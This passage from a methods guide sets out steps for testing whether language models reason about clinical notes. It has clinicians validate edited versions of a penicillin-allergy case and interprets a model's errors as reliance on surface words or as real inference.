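4. Write several versions of each case without consulting the models under test. Change the patient's name, which shouldn't affect the answer. Then change who had the reaction: "Mr Hale's brother came out in hives." Finally, add a fact whose effect the reader has to infer, such as that Mr Hale later took amoxicillin twice without any problem.
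5. Have at least two clinicians answer every version independently, without seeing the intended answers. Repair or remove any version on which they disagree.
6. Estimate how many cases the test needs, counting all versions of a case as one group. Fix the models, prompts, number of attempts and scoring rules before the test begins.
7. Run every version in a fresh conversation, several times. Include an open-ended form of the question, and a control in which the model sees the question but not the notes.
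8. Give the same cases to clinicians who didn't help to write or check them, with no one seeing two versions of the same case.
9. Report accuracy on each kind of version, the share of cases with every version right, and the share right on every attempt. Where an edit removes information, report how much above-chance performance remains, corrected for answer bias.
10. Compare the errors with the list from step 2. If the model calls amoxicillin unsafe because of the brother's hives, it is probably reacting to the word. If it gets that version right but misses the later safe doses, it may be following who had the reaction without working out what the rest of the history implies. If it passes every version, limit the conclusion to the kinds of notes and changes in the test, and write new cases before testing the next model.
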